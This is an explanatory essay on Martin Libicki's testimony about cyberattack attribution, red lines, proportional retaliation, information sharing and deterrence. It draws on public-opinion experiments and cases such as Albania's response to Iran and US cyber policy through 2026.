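- **The break-even point** is 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 83 percent.

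The required confidence depends on the stakes. If doing nothing also did 10 units of harm, perhaps because the attacks would continue, 50 percent confidence would be enough. This is why Libicki called attribution a strategic question rather than one for a court. A court would demand the same standard of proof whatever the consequences.

The rule is incomplete because it assumes that retaliating against the right country has no downside. If Paraguay were guilty and would hit back, doing 1 unit of harm, the break-even point in the example would rise to about 91 percent. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting, although Libicki expected confidence to grow in the days and weeks after an attack.

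In his Cato chapter, Libicki explained why wrongful retaliation might do so much harm. In his scenario, a cyberattack strikes American infrastructure during a crisis over Iran's nuclear program, and officials say it looks like Iran's work. But the attacker might have been Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, doing Iran a favor. It might also have been a faction in Tehran trying to wreck a deal, or another state trying to frame Iran. An innocent Iran would regard American retaliation as unprovoked aggression and would have a motive to strike back. Other countries might conclude that Washington had punished Iran for opposing it, and that being innocent would not protect them either.

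Libicki wrote in 2013 that no serious cyberattack had yet turned out to be a false-flag operation, one disguised as someone else's work. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, but a government that had retaliated immediately might have hit the wrong country. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

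### Warnings and red lines

Libicki's fourth point was that the government should not "take possession of the crisis unnecessarily". Officials who describe cyberattacks as a national calamity create a public demand to do something. They then have to respond vigorously to an attack, or even to what might be preparations for one, whether or not this is wise. They also tell enemies where the country is sensitive, which tempts those who want to frighten it or provoke it into a blunder. He said it would sometimes be better to play down the damage or point out that the victim had neglected its security.

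A red line, the threshold beyond which a state says it will retaliate, creates the same trap more formally. Libicki accepted that there were good arguments for drawing one. But if an attacker crosses it, the government must either carry out its threat, perhaps before the facts are clear, or do little and weaken its other threats.

Patrick Meehan, who chaired the Homeland Security hearing, wanted clear red lines for Iran. He pointed to an Iranian plot to kill the Saudi ambassador by bombing a Washington restaurant. He argued that a regime willing to do that would also be willing to attack American infrastructure and might not be rational. Michael McCaul, who chaired the full committee, had asked why Iran destroyed computers at Saudi Aramco but only disrupted websites at American banks. Someone had told him that the Iranians were testing how far they could go. McCaul asked the witnesses at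 what point such attacks became warfare that deserved a response in kind.

This objection is serious because an attacker who is looking for the limit will have to find it by experiment if the government declines to state one. Ilan Berman, who answered first, agreed with McCaul that Iran was demonstrating what it could do. But he said the choice of response was up to the president and military leadership, which was close to Libicki's first point. The next day Michael Mazza of the American Enterprise Institute sided with the chairmen and said the United States should be clear about how it would respond to a strategic cyberattack on its soil.

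Events in Syria soon tested both views, though with chemical weapons. President Obama had said in August 2012 that their use would cross a red line. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared to strike, asked Congress for approval, and then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons. Critics have said that he damaged American credibility, which is the harm Libicki described. But the threat of a strike also helped produce the agreement, and without a red line there might have been no threat. More recently, *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defense institute RUSI, recommended combining some ambiguity with credible signals, especially when governments set red lines for cyber operations.

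Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was more sympathetic to Libicki. She asked how officials could talk about cyber threats without making the response too military. He suggested that the country adopt the attitude, as far as it could, that "these things happen to computers all the time", and treat attacks as annoyances of varying severity. Others would then have less reason to attack, because they would achieve less. In his Cato chapter, he explains that an attacker may want to scare the United States out of doing something or goad it into doing something foolish, and that playing down the attack frustrates both aims.

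Clarke was not quite satisfied. She said that average Americans did not want to find their medical records for sale in Russia. Libicki answered that nearly all of this was already a crime, that the police could often not reach the criminals, and that better defenses therefore mattered more. He hoped that better defenses could reduce the threat enough for foreign policymakers to start ignoring it. But companies spend money on security partly because they are alarmed, and a government that calls attacks an annoyance may find it harder to make them spend more.

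### Does the public demand retaliation?

In the Cato chapter, Libicki predicted that if a cyberattack killed few people or none, there would be few dramatic videos and public demand for revenge would be muted. Researchers have since tested this in survey experiments, showing randomly chosen groups different versions of an attack and asking how the country should respond.

Kreps and Schneider (2019) compared people's responses to cyberattacks and to physical attacks with the same effects. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, they found that people were less willing to retaliate for the cyberattacks.

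Public support for retaliation depends heavily on whether an attack kills people. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, had earlier found that American casualties sharply raised support for retaliatory airstrikes. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only the lethal cyberattacks produced strong calls for military strikes, and anger was the main link between seeing the report and wanting to retaliate.

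Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked Americans about attacks that varied in several features at once and found that respondents generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. But they were willing to escalate as either economic damage or casualties rose. A very expensive attack might therefore produce the public demand that Libicki expected only from a deadly one.

People also care whether the government has the right culprit. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. The effect depended on who the suspect was and on the respondent's party. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to whether the suspected country was an ally or a rival. Respondents' views roughly matched Libicki's attribution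 rule, but with a bias that is dangerous if someone is trying to frame a country that Americans already dislike.

A real case points the same way. In 2020 Russian spies entered American government networks through doctored updates from the software company SolarWinds. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that when pollsters asked 2,500 Americans how they would like the government to respond, most did not support retaliation. But the hack was espionage and did not cut off anyone's power.

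The evidence generally supports Libicki's prediction for attacks that kill nobody. Unless a blackout of the Midwest killed people or caused enormous losses, the evidence also weakens his 2011 argument that it would make Americans want to fight China. The experiments varied the attack but did not test his claim that years of official alarm would increase the demand for revenge. If the public is as restrained as the experiments suggest, a president may have more freedom to do little in response than Libicki feared.

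### Giving the attacker a way out

Libicki's fifth point was that the United States should tell a story about the attack that helps end the crisis. It might present itself as a victim, as an enforcer of international rules, or as a superpower demanding respect. The story also needs a role for the attacker, sometimes one that lets the attacker stop without humiliation. He thought there was a fair chance that an attack had resulted from a miscalculation, an accident, spying that went wrong, or an official acting without orders. Calling such an attack a second Pearl Harbor makes it hard for anyone to apologize for it.

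Sixth, the United States should decide which international norms it wants. Washington and Beijing had just agreed to hold talks on the subject. Libicki had taken part in nearly four years of unofficial talks with the Chinese, which had produced little. He mostly raised questions for the committee. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilian from military targets, but the two often share networks. A neutral country may not know that an attack is passing through its territory. He also asked whether treating unlimited espionage as grounds for war was in America's interest, and how well states would need to monitor compliance with a rule for it to be worth having.

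### Why proportional retaliation misfires

The seventh point was to manage escalation wisely. Libicki objected that answering each attack with one of equal size may not limit a conflict, because the two sides may never agree on the size of either attack. An equal reply is meant to show the other side that it will gain nothing by going further. But the attacker and the defender may misjudge the effect of the first attack in different ways, and the same confusion then affects the reply.

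In a hypothetical case, Iranian hackers try to take an American bank's website offline for an hour. Their flood of traffic also overloads a phone exchange, and a city loses its emergency line for a day. From abroad, the hackers see only the bank outage they intended. American officials see the loss of the emergency line and assume that Iran meant to cause it. To respond in proportion, they disable an Iranian phone exchange, intending to keep it down for a day. But the equipment is older than they thought, and the exchange stays down for a week. Iranian officials compare a week without phones with an hour's disruption at a bank, and conclude that the United States has escalated. American officials will then see whatever Iran does next as a second unprovoked attack.

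In this example, Iran and the United States have both tried to be moderate. Libicki compared the situation to "playing tennis on a rock-strewn court". The two governments could reduce the confusion by talking, but Iran would first have to admit the attack, and Washington would have to reveal what it had done and what it knew.

Libicki thought that a purely digital exchange would at least have limits, because each side could disconnect and repair its systems. Physical retaliation has no such limits, and the Cato chapter warned that it would bring nuclear war closer. At the Foreign Affairs hearing, Mazza warned instead that if cyberattacks offer a step between peace and bombing, Beijing may underestimate how risky armed conflict is.

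So far, no exchange of cyberattacks has by itself grown into a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) defines stability as a process in which a push in one direction produces pressure back toward the starting point. It argues that cyber conflict has been stable in this sense, but that circumstances could change and cyber capabilities could then invite war. Libicki's tennis match is more worrying in a crisis, when each side already expects the worst, than in normal times.

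### Albania's answer to Iran

On 15 July 2022 hackers disabled many of the Albanian government's online services and destroyed data. Albania, a small NATO member, shelters an Iranian opposition group that Tehran regards as terrorist. Investigators from Microsoft and the FBI helped trace the attack to the Iranian state, which denied responsibility. Nearly eight weeks later, on 7 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave.

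Rama's government had reportedly also considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but decided against it. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead members to invoke Article 5 and that they would decide case by case, so the alliance had already adopted Libicki's view that countries decide whether an attack is an act of war. Albania also followed much of his other advice by taking time, gathering evidence that others accepted, and choosing a penalty that killed nobody. The White House supported Albania, citing a norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public.

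Restraint kept the dispute from becoming a war, but it did not stop the attacks. Within days of Albania's response, hackers struck the Albanian police and disrupted the computers that control border crossings. The FBI and CISA judged that this was probably retaliation for the public accusation and the break in relations. Rama had called his response proportionate, but Iran evidently did not see it that way. The United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry that month, but the group that had claimed the first attack later claimed others, including one on Albania's parliament in December 2023.

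## Preventing and deterring cyberattacks: software flaws, shared warnings and threats of retaliation

Libicki ended his spoken testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security on 20 March 2013 by discussing prevention. He said that one of the best ways to avoid a September 12 in cyberspace was to avoid a September 11, and he suggested three measures. The government should spend money on removing flaws from widely used software, and operators should disconnect industrial control systems from the internet. Anyone gathering information about attacks should get it from security firms and software makers as well as from the victims, because a hacked chemical company, for example, often understands less about what happened than the specialists it hired afterward.

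### Removing flaws and disconnecting machines

Libicki reasoned that a catastrophic cyberattack would need malicious software, and that such software works only because ordinary programs have flaws. The world was then spending $60 billion a year on security, but only a tiny part went to eliminating those flaws. In 2015 he told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, of about $70 billion spent each year, not much more than $10 million, or roughly one dollar in 7,000, went to rewards for people who found flaws. He guessed that another $10 million from the government could do a lot. A repair also helps everyone who installs it, including small firms with no security staff.

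A Pentagon trial in 2016 suggests Libicki was right about the price. The Pentagon offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws in its websites. In a month, 1,410 people sent in 1,189 reports, and the whole program cost $150,000.

Defenders may not find the same flaws that attackers are using. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders would discover only about 6 percent of a typical stockpile in a year. If that is right, paying for discoveries would hurt criminals who rely on well-known flaws much more than it would hurt a government with its own stockpile.

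AI has since made this kind of work faster. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software. This is close to Libicki's first measure, except that a company is providing the help instead of the government. The same ability also helps attackers. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Defenders also have to install each repair before it protects them, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

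Libicki thought isolating control systems would probably reduce the chance of a catastrophe more than anything else. In a 2017 written answer to Representative Jacky Rosen, published by the House Committee on Armed Services, he said the electric grid should be cut off from the outside world and not merely put behind firewalls, many of which let intruders through. He also said utilities should have to prove the isolation by letting testers try to break in. He suggested a temporary law, limited to the grid, so that Congress could see whether it worked.

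An attack on Ukraine in December 2015 supports Libicki's argument for isolation. Hackers cut power to more than 230,000 people after reaching the grid's controls through remote connections, the kind of route that isolation would close. Isolation did not keep out Stuxnet, but few attackers could repeat that operation.

Libicki applied similar reasoning to data. When Representative Stephanie Murphy asked about a projected shortage of 1.8 million cybersecurity workers, he suggested finding ways to need fewer of them. His example was the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In 2015 the government had disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen security-clearance files from the agency. Libicki asked whether OPM had to ask applicants the security-clearance questions, store the answers digitally or make them available online. Later in the hearing he said that "a lot of cybersecurity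 means saying no to people."

### Why he expected little from shared warnings

Libicki's 2015 testimony dealt with President Obama's plan to get companies and government to share more information about attacks. Obama had recently said there was "only one way" to defend the country, and that it was through such sharing. Libicki supported the plan but thought it took up far too much of the attention Congress and the press gave to cybersecurity.

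He also thought the plan's supporters had concentrated on the least promising kind of information sharing. People can tell software makers about flaws, which leads to better software. They can also study past attacks to learn which defenses are worth buying, which would help security managers who "cannot afford both belts and suspenders". The plan instead dealt mainly with signatures, the traces that identify a group of hackers, such as samples of their software or internet addresses they use. One victim reports the signatures, and other companies program their systems to look for them.

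For this to work, Libicki said, four things have to be true:

1. The same groups carry out many attacks, spread over enough time for a warning to be useful.
2. Each group leaves similar traces every time.
3. Victims find the traces fairly quickly. At the time, sophisticated intrusions typically went unnoticed for about a year, and outsiders discovered most of them.
4. The hackers do not change their methods, even when sharing becomes so common that the old methods stop working.

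Shared warnings had a mixed record. The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 used the same internet addresses as those who had attacked South Korean banks and broadcasters the year before. But when Mandiant published the signatures of the Chinese unit APT1, the unit resumed within months using new ones. Libicki compared the plan to antivirus software, which had lost much of its value because attackers tested their programs against it before releasing them.

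The fourth condition matters most, because sharing itself gives hackers a reason to adapt. Libicki told The Christian Science Monitor that the main effect of sharing would be to make hackers adapt, and that the expensive system would then be "fairly useless". Only 13 percent of the experts the newspaper polled thought the plan would significantly reduce breaches.

But making hackers change their methods may help more than he allowed, though he accepted that it would mean more work for them and that some would give up. Jason Healey told the House Committee on Armed Services in 2017 that Chinese hackers had once been able to use a single flaw against all the big defense contractors. According to his colleagues, the contractors now shared information so well that the hackers needed a different flaw for each company. If this secondhand account is true, sharing had made spying on the industry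 much harder.

Libicki also worried about small companies. He estimated that firms with fewer than about 1,000 employees could not afford a chief information security officer, and most would not pay $10,000 a year to join a sharing group. Healey's experience suggests that the membership problem can be fixed cheaply, at least in banking. He had helped run the banks' sharing group when it served only paying members, mostly on Wall Street. A Treasury grant of about $2 million paid for new technology, on condition that the group include all of the country's more than 13,000 financial institutions.

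Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 and wrote it to expire after ten years. The law protects companies from some lawsuits and other legal risks when they share information about threats and defenses under its rules. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, returned on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that on 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026.

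In September 2026 the House approved another extension, this time to 11 December (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Industry groups want a long-term renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Whatever companies think of the value of signatures, they have trouble planning around legal protection that may expire in a few weeks.

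### The four requirements for deterrence

In 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of Cyber Command, asked Congress for more ability to attack foreign networks, so that the United States could deter attacks on its own. Libicki's 2017 testimony was a reply to that request. He said that a country which wants to deter cyberattacks by threatening retaliation needs at least four things:

- **Attribution:** it must be able to identify the attacker and convince others that it is right.
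- **Thresholds:** it must tell other countries which acts will bring retaliation.
- **Credibility:** others must believe that it will carry out the threat.
- **Capability:** it must be able to do so.

Libicki thought capability was the least in doubt. Besides Stuxnet, he cited the methods revealed by Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013.

Threats of retaliation still had limits. North Korea has less to fear from a cyberattack because it depends so little on computers. Retaliation also takes preparation, since hackers usually need to get into a system long before they attack it. Libicki told Rosen that this was largely why the United States had not used cyberattacks against Libya in 2011. It had no good reason to break into Libyan air defenses until the Arab Spring, when there was no time left to do it.

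Libicki said attribution had improved greatly, but he expected some of the improvement to disappear if deterrence began to work. Hackers who face no serious punishment have little reason to hide who they are, but they will try harder to hide once punishment becomes severe. As he put it, "attribution will be good until it becomes useful". He also said the government had done a poor job of explaining its attributions to the public.

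His main evidence came from two cases. In November 2014 hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and published its executives' emails, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea in a public statement, using only 140 words to explain why. The United States imposed sanctions on a few people. Someone also cut off North Korea's internet access for a while, but Washington avoided taking credit.

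In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the emails appeared online during the presidential campaign. President Obama responded with sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats. Libicki thought that the Russians probably believed they had helped defeat a candidate they disliked, and that this mattered far more to them than losing a few diplomats. Members of the incoming Trump administration then questioned whether the punishment was justified.

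Libicki conceded that the mild responses may have been wise, since neither hack did enormous harm and a confrontation would have been risky. But those responses had left American credibility on "the floor". It would take one serious response to make retaliation seem possible and several to make it seem likely, and each would be risky. Secret retaliation would not help much, because other countries would not learn from it.

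A government also has to consider the rest of its relationship with the attacker. When Iran disrupted American banks' websites in 2012, stopping Iran's nuclear program mattered more to Washington than responding to the attacks. Representative Elise Stefanik asked Libicki what he would have done differently from the Obama administration. He said that if the government called an attack unacceptable, it needed to make a better case and hit back harder. If it was not ready to do that, he said, "maybe you shouldn't make so big a deal" of the attack.

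### Where should the threshold be?

Libicki spent most of his 2017 statement on thresholds, which he thought got the least attention. Even the smallest nuclear explosion on American soil would obviously demand a response. But a cyberattack can be anything from a brief network fault to a national catastrophe, so someone has to decide which ones are worth the president's time.

Retaliating for every violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American computer-crime law, would be the simplest rule, but people break that law millions of times, including every time a hacker takes over a home computer to send spam. The law also covers espionage, which the United States itself carries out constantly. And if Washington can punish foreigners for breaking its laws, a government that bans criticism can claim the same right against Americans who criticize it online.

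A Pentagon official had suggested that the country should worry about the top 2 percent of attacks. Libicki pointed out that nobody can say which attacks are in the top 2 percent without first counting all of them, and that there is no minimum size for what counts as an attack.

A dollar threshold has a similar problem. Sony reported losses of only $35 million, but that figure probably left out much of the harm, such as damage to its executives' reputations. The government also hadn't used money as its test. Iran's 2014 attack on the Las Vegas Sands casino company did about as much damage as the Sony attack and brought no response. Officials instead said the Sony attack threatened free speech and the DNC hack threatened political independence.

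Critical infrastructure, such as power and water, seems clearer because the government publishes a list of what counts, but it can change that list after an attack. Some people tried to argue that Sony was critical infrastructure, and the government added election systems after the DNC hack. Libicki thought adding election systems was proper, but a country cannot deter an attack on something it lists only afterward.

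The laws of armed conflict have the advantage of already being international law. But they were written for physical combat and are based on destruction and injury, so they might not cover a cyberattack that bankrupted a trading firm.

They also encourage the view that spying is acceptable and attacking is not, which is not quite American policy. In 2015 the United States got China to agree to stop stealing commercial secrets for its companies. The DNC hack was espionage, and Libicki thought the United States would not have responded if the Russians had not released the emails.

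Libicki considered setting the threshold for retaliation so low that the country could tolerate any attack below it. The government would then have to respond to many small attacks or lose credibility. If small and large attacks brought the same punishment, a hacker who expected to be caught might as well do more damage.

Libicki preferred to base thresholds on norms, meaning rules that a country accepts for itself as well as for others. The United States could draw a red line against a repeat of the OPM theft, but it could not call the theft a violation of a norm, because American intelligence chiefs had admitted they would have done the same to China. It could invoke a norm against commercial espionage, because it could plausibly say that it did not engage in it. For the DNC case, Libicki suggested a norm against stealing private material and publishing it for political ends.

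Libicki concluded that until there was a better basis for thresholds, the United States might have to limit retaliation to attacks that obviously deserved it. It could use less obvious cases to announce what it would respond to next time. This is fair, but it lets the first country to invent a new kind of attack use it once without retaliation, and the DNC hack suggests that once may be enough. He also wrote that an attack that blacked out the country "clearly cannot go unanswered". That leaves less room for choice than his 2013 advice, although the answer need not be military.

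Later evidence weakened Libicki's best example of a norm. Chinese commercial hacking seemed to fall after the 2015 agreement, and both he and Healey cited this as a success. By November 2018, however, the US Trade Representative was reporting that such hacking had continued and appeared to be increasing.

### Healey and Singer

Healey thought deterrence was already working against the worst attacks. He told the House Committee on Armed Services that in all the years of warnings about an electronic Pearl Harbor, no country had used a cyberattack to kill Americans. Below that level, he saw a free-for-all in which the United States was "throwing as well as taking punches". He was therefore less concerned than Libicki about defining thresholds. The Sony and DNC attacks had not broken any of the norms American diplomats had proposed, and he expected clever opponents to keep finding gaps. He wanted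 the government to prepare and practice possible responses.

The absence of deadly attacks is weaker evidence than Healey suggested. Other countries may have feared retaliation, but they may also have lacked the ability to attack or seen nothing to gain. Healey's warning about the free-for-all is more persuasive. In his written statement, he pointed out that the United States had struck Iran first in cyberspace, and that a country that believes it is hitting back is hard to deter. He thought cyber conflict might be the most escalatory kind of conflict ever, and advised Congress to treat any attempt at deterrence as an experiment.

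Peter Singer wanted to restore deterrence, mainly by punishing Russia. He urged Congress to write the sanctions into law, strengthen them, and target the foreign wealth of Vladimir Putin and his allies. But he agreed with Libicki that more hacking power would not solve the problem. Singer said Snowden's leaks had left no doubt about what America could do, "and yet, as we see, the attacks continue."

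Singer's model for deterrence by denial was Estonia, where vetted volunteers, including bankers and hackers, test important systems and help in emergencies. Libicki also emphasized defense when Representative Tom O'Halleran complained that defending cost far more than attacking. Libicki said that even with a perfect policy of deterrence, the country would still face criminals and disloyal insiders, while good defenses work against everyone.

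### American policy since 2018

In 2018 Cyber Command adopted a different approach, called persistent engagement. Its teams operate continuously in foreign networks, where they look for hackers' tools, warn possible victims and disrupt operations before they reach the United States, rather than waiting for an attack and then deciding whether to retaliate. The Pentagon called this "defending forward". President Trump also made it easier for the military to act without a long White House review, which the committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, had complained about at the 2017 hearing. On the day of the November 2018 elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company known for spreading propaganda on American social media.

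This avoids the threshold problem, since the military no longer needs a particular attack to justify acting. But Libicki had already written to Representative Trent Franks that if hackers themselves remain free, disrupting them can at best postpone an attack and force them to find new tools and new ways in. "At best, this buys six months," he estimated, though taking down a network of hijacked computers might gain somewhat more time. Volt Typhoon's return after an American crackdown fits that estimate. Six months may still be valuable before an election or during a crisis, but the military has to keep repeating the work.

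As of late 2026, the United States still has no public threshold of the kind Libicki wanted. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 makes changing adversaries' behavior its first aim and promises both offensive and defensive operations. In practice, other interests still compete with deterrence. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a spying campaign against phone companies, to protect a trade truce.

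The government has become more open about its own abilities. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". Libicki told Representative Rob Wittman in 2017 that such hints could remind other countries of their weaknesses, but might also look too aggressive or give away methods. If Trump was referring to a cyberattack, the hint also makes it harder for the United States to argue for a norm against attacking a city's power supply.
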